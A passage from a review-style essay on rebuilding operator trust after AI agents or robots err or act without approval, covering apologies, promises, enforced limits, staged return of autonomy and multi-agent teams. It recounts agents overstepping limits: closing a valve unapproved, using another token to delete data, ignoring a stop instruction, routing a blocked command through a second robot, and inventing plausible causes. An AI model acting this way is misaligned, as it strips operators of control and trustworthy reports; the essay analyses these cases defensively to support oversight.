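The wording also did not affect how willing participants were to take the teammate's next piece of advice. Willingness dropped after the mistake in every group. These averages call for some caution, because one of them, 6.09, is above the top of the six-point scale described in the paper. Some participants said afterwards that the explanation had reassured them, while others became suspicious of the system because a borrowed weapon could fool it.

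An apology's effect may also depend on who hears it. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, ran the same online study with 64 civilians and 65 members of the Dutch military. Participants watched videos of house searches in which a small drone scouted ahead and missed either a thief or a smoking bomb. The drone then told half of them that a camera fault had caused the mistake and apologised for putting them in danger, while the other half received no message.

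Among civilians, trust on a six-point scale rose by 0.80 after the apology and by 0.34 after silence, a significant difference (eta squared = 0.08). The difference was not significant among military participants (p = 0.174). In conversations afterwards, a few of them said that colleagues say "I was wrong" or "I misjudged the situation", but seldom "I am sorry".

That explanation is sensible, but it rests on a few conversations. Kox and colleagues also analysed the two samples separately and did not test whether the apology worked differently in each. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another can easily come from the same underlying effect. Military participants' trust also recovered, by 0.73 points on average, compared with 0.57 among civilians. Much of the recovery in both groups may have happened because the drone made no further mistakes.

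Some people may also find a machine's regret more believable than others do. Before the warehouse job began, Esterwood and Robert asked participants how much they thought the robot could feel, and how much it could plan and act on intentions. Apologies worked better on people who thought the robot more capable of feeling. For each extra point on the feelings scale, the change in trust was 0.44 points more favourable after an apology, 0.32 after a denial and 0.15 when the robot said nothing. This belief made no difference to how well promises worked. Beliefs about planning and intentions did not reliably change the effect of any repair.

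The result for denials did not differ reliably from the result for silence (p = 0.147), so it is weaker than it looks. The result for apologies did differ reliably from silence (p = 0.025), but people who see feelings in robots probably differ from other people in other ways too, and nobody tested whether persuading someone that a robot has feelings would make its apologies work.

Esterwood and Robert suggest that designers could encourage such beliefs, for instance with a friendlier manner, but warn that this may be deceptive. It could also backfire, because in another study that Esterwood summarises, apologies, denials and promises from a human-like robot left people with a lower opinion of its integrity than the same words from a machine-like one.

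For an operator, the main weakness of "sorry" is that it contains no information about the next valve.

### Promises and repeated violations

A promise is about future conduct, so people can judge it by what the agent does in the next similar situation. In the warehouse, the robot said "I'll do better next time and get the right box", but three boxes later it brought another wrong one.

Esterwood reports that in the earlier warehouse study, no strategy had fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity after three violations. Apologies, explanations and promises all did about equally well. The study measured trustworthiness only once, at the end, so it can't show whether a repair worked at first and then lost its effect. Webb and colleagues add that the robot may have made its next mistake before trust had time to recover.

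A follow-up study by the same group measured trust after each violation and found that the repairs had a significant effect only after the second. But Esterwood and Robert found that apologies and denials kept working through all three violations among people who attributed a good deal of feeling to the robot. Nobody has yet reconciled these results.

It would be worrying if explanations, apologies or promises had fully restored trust in the warehouse robot, because it was wrong three times out of ten. People who trusted it less after the third wrong box were judging it correctly.

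Promises are especially weak coming from an agent built on a language model. The agent may keep no record of the promise after the session ends, or the software may drop it during a long session, as Summer Yue believed had happened to her instruction to wait. An operator should ask what has changed to ensure the agent keeps its promise. If nothing has, the promise is only a prediction of the agent's behaviour, and the violation is a reason to doubt it.

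### When to speak

An agent can start explaining itself before anything has gone wrong. In the study of civilians and military personnel, each participant also saw one drone that gave its level of certainty, such as "70% certainty" that a floor was clear, and one that didn't. Civilians trusted the two about equally at first. After the missed danger, their trust was 0.43 points higher in the drone that had stated its certainty. Military participants also trusted that drone more on average, but after the mistake their trust in it did not fall significantly less than their trust in the other drone.

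For an unapproved action, the equivalent would be a robot that warns at the start of a shift that it sometimes confuses the valves it is allowed to close with those it isn't. The warning would be useful, but the operator should respond by keeping the robot away from all valves.

Researchers disagree about when an agent should respond to a violation. Kox and colleagues describe an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which an apology straight after a costly mistake did not help, but an apology given when people next had to decide whether to trust the robot did. Webb and colleagues cite the same experiment as a reason for speaking during the violation itself. In the 2021 shooter game, trust recovered even though the apology came soon after the mistake.

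An operator can't wait for this question to be settled, because a closed valve may be raising the pressure somewhere else. The robot has to report the facts immediately, whatever the effect on trust. It can then repeat the main point when it next asks to close a valve, since that is when the operator has to decide whether to rely on the robot.

### From mistakes to disregard of authority

Most of these experiments tested explanations, apologies or promises after a mistake or bad advice, such as a wrong box, a missed enemy or an undetected bomb. People who hear an apology for a wrong box want to know whether the robot can find the right one, whereas an operator whose agent acted without approval wants to know whether it will keep to its limits, which even a very capable agent may not do.

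A few experiments come closer to testing an agent that acts without approval. One robot left an agreed route, another departed from a person's directions, and a third declined a request. The partner who chose speed over safety did so with someone else's safety. But the participants in these studies did not lead a team in which certain decisions were reserved for them. Kroon's participants did, but all of them received a promise, so that experiment can't show whether the promise helped.

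The studies were also short, so they are better evidence about the first few minutes after a violation than about the following month. Most of them took place in games where participants had little at stake.

### Two messages about the same valve

Suppose the plant robot detects solvent vapour and closes a valve without asking. A poor message to the operator might read:

> I'm so sorry about the valve! I take full responsibility, and I promise it won't happen again. The leak has stopped and nobody was hurt.

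This message might well restore trust. It expresses regret, accepts responsibility and makes a promise. It also draws attention to a good outcome, and doing so had a strong effect in the experiment by the river. But the operator still doesn't know which valve the robot closed, whether it is still closed or why the robot didn't ask. The message also doesn't mention that the robot needed approval. An operator dealing with several alarms could read it as a report of good work with an unnecessary apology.

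A better message would be:

> At 10:42 I closed valve 12 in the east corridor without asking for your approval, which I need to close any valve. The valve is still closed. You can reopen it from the control room, but I recommend checking the pressure first, because I have readings only from this corridor. I can't undo any effect on the batch. My log shows a vapour alarm at 10:41 and no request to you. It doesn't show why I sent no request. Since 10:44 the control system has blocked all valve commands from me, and only you can lift the block.

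Some parts of this message have experimental support and others are a matter of judgement:

| Part of the message | Why include it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot did | The operator has to find the valve and correct the plan | Judgement. In the 2021 game every group heard an admission of the mistake, so its effect is unknown |
| Which limit it crossed | The operator can tell a violation from a routine report | Judgement. None of these experiments tested it |
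| What the operator can and can't undo | The operator may have only minutes to act | Judgement. An offer to put things right is a recognised part of an apology, but none of these experiments tested it separately |
| What the robot knows about the cause | The operator can start looking in the right place | Some evidence. Reasons helped in the route and firefighting experiments, but a wrong reason helped too |
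| What has changed | The operator can check it, unlike a promise | Judgement. The evidence on promises gives little reason to rely on words alone |

The message does not include "sorry". For civilian staff, the evidence slightly favours adding it, and one short sentence would do no harm if it came after the facts. A military team might prefer "I was wrong to close it". Either way, the robot shouldn't use the stopped leak as an excuse. It should report the gas reading, which the operator needs, alongside the other readings.

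The control software should fill in the times, the valve number and the state of the block from its own records. If the robot runs on a language model, the model should not write the sentence about the cause, because it could produce a convincing reason as easily as the PocketOS agent produced a confession. The operator can rely on "It doesn't show why", even though it may be less satisfying to read.

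The operator should get a second message when the engineers have found the cause. If the robot mistook valve 12 for one it was allowed to close, the message should say so and describe the repair. If the robot recognised the valve but skipped the approval request to save time, the message should say that just as plainly, even though the operator will probably trust the robot less than if the message had falsely blamed a faulty sensor.

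## Changing what the agent may do after a violation

The plant robot's better message ended by saying that the control system had blocked all its valve commands since 10:44, which the operator could check. Unlike words alone, changing an agent's authority, or its access to the things it acts on, can reduce what the operator could lose if the agent oversteps again. It can also give the operator a fact to test the same day instead of a prediction about the agent's conduct.

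Economists have studied a similar arrangement between people called posting a hostage, in which one party puts up something valuable and forfeits it if it cheats. Raub (2004) lists three ways this can promote trust. The hostage binds the party by making cheating less attractive, it compensates the other side if cheating happens anyway, and it signals qualities that the other side can't observe. Binding works very well for robots, since a robot whose commands have no effect cannot close a valve. Any compensation would have to come from the company that built or runs the robot. The signal is doubtful, because a robot gives up nothing it values when it loses access to a valve, unlike a manufacturer that stakes its factory on its honesty.

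### Penalties and monitoring between people

The signal seems to matter a great deal when people judge other people. In *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression*, Dirks, Kim and colleagues (2011) ran four experiments on two responses that go beyond words: penance, in which the offender bears a punishment, and regulation, which is meant to prevent a repeat. *Regaining trust after a transgression* (2011), a University of Southern California news release, describes the set-ups. In two experiments, participants played a game with a virtual partner who at some point kept all the money the pair had earned. In the other two, they judged a fictional chief executive who asked employees to take a pay cut and then broke a promise to refuse his own dividends.

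Penance and regulation could both restore trust, but only to the extent that participants thought the offender repented. Apologies worked the same way. Participants also found signs of repentance more informative after a lapse of competence than after a lapse of integrity, so such signs would probably help less when an agent recognised the rule and skipped it. In the news release, Kim gives the example of a US congressman who resigned after a scandal. Because people saw that others had forced him out, they couldn't tell from his resignation whether he was sorry.

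Nakayachi and Watabe (2005), in *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events*, compared voluntary and imposed safeguards. In their second experiment, 307 Japanese students read that a well-known fast-food chain had been using chicken from Thailand, where bird flu had broken out. In every version, the chain changed its supplier. In one, it also offered to let a committee of academics and consumers inspect it on demand, and promised to close down if the committee found any deception. In another, it accepted the same terms after the government and consumer groups demanded them. In both inspection versions, the committee found no problems and disbanded. A control group read nothing about inspections.

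| Measure, on scales from 1 to 5 | Safeguard offered | Safeguard imposed | No safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in ratings of honesty and concern for customers | -0.02 | -0.70 | -0.86 |
| Change in ratings of ability | -0.12 | -0.37 | -0.45 |
| Willingness to eat there afterwards | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.33 |

The voluntary safeguard brought opinions of the chain almost back to where they had started. The imposed one was not significantly better than no safeguard. In an earlier experiment with a piano maker that had recalled instruments for risk of electric shock, the voluntary offer also did better, with ratings for honesty and concern of 3.81 against 2.77.

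The last row of the table shows that students were as willing to eat at the chain after an imposed safeguard as after a voluntary one, and significantly more willing than the control group. People may therefore rely on someone they have a low opinion of if somebody has checked on them. The result could also be due to the clean inspections rather than the safeguard itself, because the control group never read about any inspections.

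Their third experiment tested what happens when a safeguard is removed. Each of 43 students could give up to 500 yen to a partner, who was really one of the experimenters. The money tripled, and the partner could come back and split it or leave with all of it. Before the first round, the partner left a wallet and phone in the room, either because he offered to or because the experimenter told him to. Students gave about the same amount in both cases. The experimenter then pretended that this had been a mistake and restarted the game without the wallet and phone. Students now gave more to the partner who had offered to leave them and less to the one who had been told to.

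That result only just reached significance, and the partner hadn't betrayed anyone beforehand. If it holds for agents, an operator who has forced a restriction on a robot may trust it less when the restriction ends than when it began. In that case, the robot's engineers would do better to offer the restriction before the operator demands it. It is unknown whether an offer means anything when it comes from a machine. In Kroon's rescue game, RescueBot gave up authority unprompted, and this made no significant difference to trust compared with a promise alone, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

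### Stopping the action and undoing it

In the first minutes after a violation, stopping the agent is more urgent for the operator than repairing trust, because the agent may still be acting. Anyone who sees this should be able to stop it, including the technician on the floor. Stopping loses a few seconds and whatever work the agent was doing. It can also do harm. A robot that halts while turning a valve may leave it partly open, which can be worse than fully open or shut. Designers therefore have to choose a safe stopping point for each action beforehand.

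A stop fails if it depends on the agent's cooperation, as Summer Yue found when she messaged the agent that was deleting her emails. It also fails if the action finishes before a person can interrupt it, as with the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. For actions that fast, the only useful stop is a built-in delay before they take effect.

The operator should decide whether to undo the action, because that decision is usually reserved for the operator too. A robot that reopens valve 12 to correct its earlier action, without asking, has taken a second unapproved action. Reopening the valve may also be dangerous if the technician has seen it closed and started work on the pipe behind it. Before reversing the action, the operator has to find out who has relied on the new state, which can take longer than the reversal itself.

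Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed, and a follow-up asking the recipient to ignore the email only limits the damage. Even a complete reversal can destroy evidence if it overwrites a log or file that an investigator needs, so someone should copy these first. The operator may also decide to leave the result alone. If closing valve 12 stopped a leak, it would make no sense to reopen it just because the agent closed it without approval.

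### Withdrawing access and requiring approval

The next choice is to take away the access that the agent misused. The operator should be able to suspend it at once, without having to prove anything, while the engineers work out what happened. The plant then loses the work the agent did with that access. If the technician has to walk to every valve the robot used to close, each closure might take four minutes instead of ten seconds, which is a long delay during a leak. Suspending the access should therefore include naming a person to do the work in the meantime.

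Teams often withdraw too little or too much of an agent's permission. If they block the robot only from valve 12, it can still confuse valve 13 with something else. Switching the robot off also stops its gas readings, which nobody had complained about, and may leave the corridor less safe than before the violation. The right scope depends on the cause, which is rarely known on the first day, so it makes sense to block the robot from all valves at first and narrow the block later.

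Once the engineers have an explanation, the operator can replace the block with a requirement for approval. But the robot already needed approval to close a valve, which is why the closure was a violation, so telling it to ask from now on would add nothing to the existing rule. The team can instead make the control system enforce that rule by accepting a valve command only after the operator has approved it. Or the team can widen the rule so that the robot also has to ask before it resets a ventilation fan or closes a fire door, which it used to do without approval.

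Enforcing the old rule adds almost no work, because the operator should have been getting those requests anyway, but widening the rule can add a lot. If the robot operates fans and doors thirty times a shift and the operator needs twenty seconds to read and answer each request, the operator spends ten minutes per shift on requests. Each request also interrupts the operator and leaves the robot idle until it is answered. The manager should have a say in this decision, since it uses staff time. A wide rule may also lead to approval fatigue.

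### Limits the agent promises and limits the system enforces

Each of these measures can either rely on the agent to follow an instruction to leave the valves alone or have the control system reject any valve command the agent sends. The two can look identical on the operator's screen.

The operator can verify an enforced limit. An engineer makes the robot send a close command to valve 12 while the pressure is low and closing the valve would do no harm, and the operator watches the control system reject it. The test should cover every route the robot could use to command the valve. A limit tied to the agent's usual credentials would have failed at PocketOS, where the agent found another token. A block at the valve's controller is safer than one in the robot's settings.

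An operator cannot test a promised limit this way. Even after seeing the robot ask for approval ten times, the operator cannot know that it will ask the next time, especially if the violation happened under conditions that seldom recur.

The promised limit does have one advantage. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* reports work by Deepak Malhotra and colleagues suggesting that non-binding agreements let each party infer that the other's motives are good, and so can build more trust in the long run. People learn something about someone who keeps an agreement they could have broken, but if a working block keeps a robot away from the valves for a month, they don't learn whether it would have left the valves alone without the block.

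The plant can recover some of this information by logging rejected commands. If the robot sends a close command that the operator hasn't released, the valve stays open and the engineers know the fault is still there. An empty log is weaker evidence that the fault is gone, since the robot may not have encountered a leak, or may have stopped sending commands because its software lists the valves as unavailable.

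Constraints might work better for robots than for people. According to Robbins (2016), constraints raise trust when people already attribute another's good conduct to the situation rather than to character. Many operators presumably see a robot's conduct as the product of its settings, so an added constraint may not put them off.

### Returning authority in steps

If the robot is to be useful with valves again, someone has to give the access back. The operator and the engineers should agree on each step, and the agent's own request should carry no weight. A possible sequence for the plant looks like this:

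| Step | What the robot may do with valves | What the control system does | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Rejects every command | Whether the robot still tries |
| 2 | Recommend a closure, which the operator carries out | Rejects every command | Whether it picks the right valve |
| 3 | Close one valve after the operator approves | Accepts one command for that valve, within a minute | Whether it waits for the answer |
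| 4 | Close a valve after the operator approves | Accepts all commands and logs them | Whether it asks when nothing forces it to |

The second step tests ability and the fourth tests integrity, and a robot can pass either one and fail the other. The number of clean requests needed to pass is a statistical question. It should not be decided by elapsed time, because a robot has no chance to make a mistake during two weeks without leaks.

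The sequence takes weeks of the engineers' attention. It can also fail at release, if the operator takes the end of a formal procedure as proof that the robot is safe. The team could instead stop at the third step for good. The operator has to approve each closure in any case, so keeping the enforcement adds little work, and the team would learn from the fourth step only how the robot behaves without it. For a valve that can raise the pressure across a plant, that knowledge is probably not worth the risk.

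### Autonomy that follows estimated trust

A person decides each of those steps. Some researchers would rather have software adjust the agent's autonomy continuously, based on how much the operator seems to trust the agent. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, built and tested such a system for a team of one person and two simulated rescue robots.

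They use an unusual definition of a robot's autonomy: the probability that it will override a person's instruction when the instruction conflicts with its own reasoning. At an autonomy of 0.9, the robot overrides nine out of ten such instructions. In their scenario, only the robots can detect a gas leak, so a robot on its way to shut off the gas may have good reason to refuse an instruction to fetch a victim.

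The system estimates trust from nothing but the commands and questions that pass between the person and the robots. It uses a relational event model, which treats each kind of message as something that happens at a certain rate:

rate = λ₀ × exp(θ₁S₁ + θ₂S₂ + …)

Each S is a feature of the situation, such as how often this person has sent this robot such messages before, whether the sender is the human, and how much the human trusts the robot. Each θ is the strength of that feature's influence, and λ₀ is a base rate. People report their trust in a practice phase so the software can work out the θs for each person. During the mission, the software uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of trust from the messages it observes.

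In a simplified example with invented numbers, an operator who trusts the robot asks what it is doing once every ten minutes on average, and one who distrusts it asks five times in the same period. The software initially treats trust and distrust as equally likely. If the operator asks four times in ten minutes, the software calculates a 92 per cent chance of distrust. If the operator doesn't ask at all, it calculates a 98 per cent chance of trust, although the operator may have been silent because they were on the telephone.

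While trust is stable, the system sets the robot's autonomy in proportion to it. The robot also tries to raise trust when it breaks down and at the start, when it is usually low. For example, the robot may explain its decision, ask for confirmation or give the probability of danger.

Sixteen students tested this in a search-and-rescue game. Each played with the adaptive robots and with robots whose autonomy stayed fixed at a level based on the trust the student had reported after practice. Students almost always finished without a gas explosion when they played with the adaptive robots, significantly more often than with the fixed ones, and they sent fewer commands. Completion times did not differ. All 16 preferred the adaptive version, though two also wanted a manual override.

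The experiment can't isolate the effect of adjusting autonomy to trust, because the adaptive robots also explained themselves and the others did not. The fixed robots may also have had too little autonomy, so they obeyed people who couldn't detect the gas. Just letting them disobey more often might have prevented as many explosions. Li and Zhang do not report checking the software's estimates of trust against participants' own reports during the missions.

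The design has a worse flaw for an operator dealing with an unapproved action. The robot gains authority when the operator trusts it, and it can send messages to raise that trust, so a good explanation can earn it the right to override the operator even if its conduct hasn't improved. The robot by the dry river kept its partners' trust with an explanation that turned out to be wrong, and under this design it would have kept its autonomy too. Estimated trust is a reasonable basis for lowering an agent's autonomy, since a distrustful operator will be uncomfortable with a robot that acts alone, but raising autonomy should depend on what the agent has done.

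### Enough trust for the mission

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, question whether robots should aim to win back lost trust, as Li and Zhang's do. They argue that a team needs trust that is good enough for the task, which they call satisficing. The amount needed changes during a mission, even if nobody has done anything wrong. A slow rover mapping an empty building needs little trust, while an unreliable drone flying close to civilians needs more than it is likely to have.

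If trust falls short, the team can try to raise it, or it can have a person take over some of the agent's decisions so that the task requires less trust. Webb and Hunt think that some morally difficult decisions will always require more trust than a robot can or should obtain, and that a person has to make them. They also allow for dampening trust, for example by warning that a task may be beyond the robot.

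With these limits in place, a repair can succeed without restoring trust to its old level. At the plant, the operator may never trust the robot as much as before it closed valve 12. That doesn't matter if the robot reads gauges, which the operator still trusts it to do, and the control system holds every valve command until the operator releases it. Restoring the old level of trust could even be a mistake, since the operator formed it before learning that the robot might skip the request for approval.

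Webb and Hunt want the team to decide in a written plan, before the mission, which tasks the robot does alone, under what conditions its autonomy changes, and whether a person or the robot itself triggers the change. After the mission, the team could use the plan to work out whether what went wrong was a technical fault, a person stepping outside their role, or a gap in the plan itself.

The framework as a whole is an untested proposal. Parts of it depend on the same kind of guesswork as Li and Zhang's system, since the robots would estimate trust from signs such as eye movements, manual overrides and how closely people keep to the robots. The support for one of these signs comes from an experiment with 22 people, in which changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. "Good enough" trust also needs a definition, and a team in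 a hurry will be tempted to decide that whatever trust it has is sufficient. Still, the idea doesn't require sensors, since an operator can go through a list of tasks after a violation and mark those the robot may no longer do alone.

### Whether tighter control defeats its purpose

There are serious arguments against restricting the agent after a violation. A new restriction may keep the violation fresh in the operator's mind, as Kroon suspected of the "Disallow" button. It also creates work for someone who may already be overloaded. And an agent that has to ask about everything saves nobody any effort, which removes the organisation's reason for having it.

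Research on organisations gives the objection some support. In *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic "Remedies" for Trust/Distrust*, Sitkin and Roth argue that formal rules and contracts address doubts about whether someone will do a task reliably, but not doubts about whether they share one's values. An enforced limit may reassure an operator who thinks the robot mixed up two valves, but an operator who thinks it puts speed above the rules will learn only that it can no longer act on that preference. In *Repairing Trust in an Organization after Integrity Violations*, Eberl, Geiger and Aßländer (2015) studied Siemens after its bribery scandal. Tighter rules were a suitable way to show outsiders that the company meant to prevent further corruption, but they also made it harder for staff to deal flexibly with customers and suppliers, and reduced their motivation.

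But the objection mostly concerns restrictions that go beyond the violation. In Kroon's game, RescueBot took over HelperBot and afterwards asked more questions about fallen trees. Enforcing an approval requirement that already applied to the robot creates no new requests, and it may save work because the operator no longer has to keep checking that the other valves are still open. Leaving the agent unrestricted also takes up attention, though this won't appear in a count of requests. If the limit reminds the operator that the robot once closed a valve without asking, that operator is better calibrated than one who has forgotten. An enforced limit also prevents the robot from closing another valve without approval, even if it restores no trust.

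The last two points don't depend on any experiment, but the effects on trust and workload do. A useful experiment would have every participant lead the plant robot through a shift in which it closes a valve without asking, confirm that they noticed, and receive the same factual report. Four groups would then continue under different conditions:

- Nothing changes.
- The control system enforces approval for valves, and the participant hears about it once.
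- The control system does the same, and a permanent sign on the screen shows that the limit is on.
- The control system does the same without the sign, and the robot also has to ask about fans and doors.

Comparing the second and third groups would measure the effect of the reminder, and comparing the second and fourth would measure the effect of the added work. The researchers would ask participants whether they expect the robot to request approval, count how often they check the valves, and record how much of their other work they finish. Near the end they would remove the limit, as Nakayachi and Watabe did with the wallet, and let participants decide whether to send the robot to a leak alone. The engineers would have repaired the fault for half of each group, with evidence of the repair in the log, and left it unrepaired for the other half. With 64 people in each group, the experiment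 would have a good chance of detecting a moderate difference between any two groups.

If the first group checked the valves least, finished the most work and sent only the repaired robots out alone, the objection would be right and the restriction would be wasted effort. If the second group did best on those measures and the fourth did worst, the results would support enforcing the limit the agent broke and leaving the rest of its authority unchanged.

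## When one agent's violation affects the rest of the team

Blocking one agent achieves little if another agent will act for it. Suppose the plant buys a second robot that can also turn valves. The control system rejects every valve command from the first robot, so the first robot asks the second to close valve 12, and the second does. The valve is closed without approval even though the block worked as designed.

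A second agent also makes it harder to tell which agent made the decision. If one robot decides to close a valve and a second robot closes it, the operator's screen shows that the second robot acted, so the operator may restrict that robot and not the one that made the decision. The operator may also begin to doubt a third robot that was reading gauges at the other end of the building.

### A shared picture of the task

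Team researchers use the term "shared mental model" for teammates' matching understanding of the task and of who is doing what. Maintaining one quickly takes more work as the team grows. If each member needs a correct belief about what every other member is doing, a team of n members needs n(n − 1) correct beliefs. That is two for a pair, six for a person with two agents, and 20 for a person with four agents.

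In Kroon's rescue game, three team members each understood the situation differently. RescueBot treated HelperBot as available when it ordered HelperBot to come, HelperBot treated the order as valid, and the operator was counting on HelperBot to stay.

People's beliefs about their teammates may matter as well as the agents' abilities. For *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?*, Musick and colleagues had 46 teams complete a simulated task and then interviewed them about it. Every team member was a person, but in two conditions the researchers led participants to believe that one or more teammates were autonomous agents. The themes of the interviews varied with the number of agents people thought were on their team, and the limits of the technology can't explain those differences because the agents weren't real. A person with two supposed agents would struggle to build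 a shared understanding of the task, possibly because they give orders without explaining their plans as they would to a colleague. An agent that hasn't been given the plan can't detect when a helper is needed elsewhere.

### Whether people judge agents singly or together

Automation researchers distinguish two ways people trust a group of machines. With component-specific trust, a person judges each machine on its own record. With system-wide trust, one machine's errors also change how much the person trusts the others.

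In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 participants do a tracking task that simulated a drone flight while monitoring two gauges, whose automated aids differed in reliability. They found system-wide trust, meaning that participants seemed to merge their experience of both aids into a single estimate for the whole system.

Helping people tell the machines apart has had mixed results. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) gave people feedback on each component's performance. People then trusted the components to different degrees, but one unreliable component still lowered trust in the reliable ones. Kluck and colleagues gave four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes, but people still judged them as a group.

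*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes both of those experiments and reports another that used voices instead. Eighty-two students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the others had a different assistant, with its own name and voice, in each room. All the lights worked perfectly for 12 rounds, then the automation in the living room failed 40 per cent of the time over the next 48. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

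| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (failing) | 47.2 | 20.9 | 44.7 | 23.8 |
| Bedroom | 45.2 | 67.8 | 46.1 | 41.9 |
| Kitchen | 46.5 | 64.5 | 45.2 | 42.8 |
| Dining room | 45.7 | 63.3 | 43.9 | 41.2 |

With four voices, trust changed significantly only for the living room. With one voice, it changed for every room, which Lopez and colleagues interpret as system-wide trust. But trust in the three working rooms rose by 18 to 23 points, so distrust did not spread. The failing room may have made the others look better by comparison. An operator could make the same mistake with robots, giving one too much freedom because another had behaved worse.

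Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the rise may also have been a correction, because students had rated perfectly reliable lights below 50 out of 100. The number of voices had no significant effect on how often students used the assistants. Nothing bad happened to students whose lights were wrong.

Experienced operators may be better at judging each agent separately. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports an experiment by Joseph Lyons and four colleagues. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots each flew six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator while monitoring four drones. In four of the missions, one drone made errors, but the pilots' trust in the other drones did not fall significantly. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no detectable difference.

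These results conflict, and the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure why. Lopez and colleagues point out that studies finding system-wide trust often put people under time pressure or gave them a second task, while their own students could work at leisure. Pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the pilots were busy too. Operators' experience fits the results somewhat better. In the 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant over several sessions, and these participants also judged each subsystem separately. But 13 pilots are too few to rule out a modest spread of distrust, and none of these experiments compared new and experienced operators on the same task.

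All of them also concerned errors of ability. An operator might reasonably treat a failed sensor as one machine's problem, but an unapproved action might make the operator wonder whether any of the agents follow the rules.

### When a second agent deserves suspicion

Judging agents together is a mistake only if they have nothing relevant in common. Suppose the first plant robot closed valve 12 because of either a fault in a rules file that both robots load or a fault in that robot alone. The operator thinks the two causes are equally likely. If the file is to blame, the second robot certainly has the fault. If it isn't, the operator puts the chance that the second robot has a similar fault at 5 per cent. With these invented numbers, the chance that the second robot is also faulty is:

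0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525

It makes sense to suspend valve commands from both robots at 52.5 per cent, even though the second has done nothing wrong. If the engineers find no fault in the file, the figure drops back to 5 per cent. The operator should then trust the second robot about as much as before, without waiting for it to earn that trust through good conduct.

Separate names and voices help people judge agents individually, which is useful if the agents are separate but can mislead if they aren't. Four assistants with different voices may all run on the same language model with the same instructions, in which case a fault in one is strong evidence about the others. Operators need a list of what their agents share, such as the model, the rules and the engineer who set them up.

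### Two robots that stopped answering

People who have just joined a team can't rely on each other's records, so they start with provisional trust, which researchers call "swift trust". Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues studied it in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024), with 22 participants in a former department store in Bristol. The participants included a police officer and a firefighter, and none had more than limited experience with robots.

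Each participant searched for gas leaks with a red robot and a blue robot, which two experimenters secretly controlled from a distance. Some checks required the participant to call a robot over. For half the participants, the robots did not respond from the third minute to the sixth. The tablet displayed a warning about a possible communications problem, and each call then produced only the message "Robot is unavailable".

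After the mission, trust was significantly lower in the group whose calls had failed. Ratings of the robots' integrity and of how much they acted as part of the team also worsened relative to the other group. The main statistical test of trust treated each person's scores before and after the mission as if they came from different people, so its exact significance is unreliable. The group with failed calls also sent almost three times as many messages, about 35 per person against 12, though some of these were repeat presses of the same button.

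In interviews, participants said their initial trust came from several sources, including the robots' appearance, the demonstration they had seen and the university behind the experiment. If trust comes from confidence in the university, one robot's violation could reduce trust in every robot the university supplies.

Some participants interpreted the failed calls as defiance. One thought the robots were being selfish and objected, "I'm in charge." Another first suspected a signal fault but started to wonder about the robots' integrity after three or four failures. A leader can apparently mistake a broken radio link for disregard for authority, which is a good reason to check whether an order arrived before deciding that an agent ignored it.

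Because both robots stopped responding at the same time, the experiment can't show whether distrust spreads from a robot that fails to one that doesn't. When the first call failed, people commonly tried the other robot, so they did not give up on both at once. People had favourites, and some thought one robot was much faster although the two had identical hardware. But they also spoke of the pair as a single system.

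Some participants said their trust recovered only partly when the robots responded again, and one described it as "half trust". Milivojevic and colleagues gave no questionnaire when communications returned, so the evidence for this recovery comes only from the interviews.

### Other people on the team

In the experiment described in *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, unethical actions by an AI teammate affected nearly every measure of trust but were mostly unrelated to participants' trust in their human teammates. By the third mission, trust in the AI had returned to its level in the first. The paper contrasts the finding on human teammates with earlier research on violations of competence, so whether an agent's violation damages trust between people may depend on the kind of violation.

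Teammates also talk to each other about agents. In *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams, on the premise that interactions among teammates can influence trust. A technician who has never had trouble with the robot may start avoiding it because the operator complained about it. If the engineers later trace the problem to an old rules file, they should tell the technician as well as the operator.

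### How much the team depends on the agent

An operator may lose more trust in an agent they can't work without. Three bachelor's theses from Delft tested this with 30 participants each, using the rescue game in which RescueBot apologised for a wrong weather forecast. Each compared people who worked independently of the robot with people who depended on it, and all three reported a significant fall in trust in the dependent group.

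Three studies reached different results on trust repair. Marcu (2023), in *The Influence of Interdependence Relationships on Trust Repair Strategies and Collaboration Fluency*, gave people a mixture of joint and separate tasks and found no significant recovery in trust (p = 0.09). Narbutas (2023), in *Agent Failure and Trust Repair in Human-Agent Teams*, made every task joint and found a clear recovery. Tanahashi (2023), in *Agent Failure, Trust Repair, and Fluency in Human-AI Teams*, made joint work optional and also found a significant recovery. Narbutas's discussion contradicts itself by describing repair first as harder for the independent group and then as slower for the group that worked jointly.

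These differences are weak evidence, because the groups were small and Marcu's result was not far from significant. Marcu also notes that participants read the apology before they filled in the questionnaire meant to record their trust after the violation. Any later rise in trust may therefore be due more to the robot's next forecast, which was correct, than to the apology. Each game had only one robot, so the theses could not test whether distrust of one robot spreads to another.

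### Repair by one agent or by the whole team

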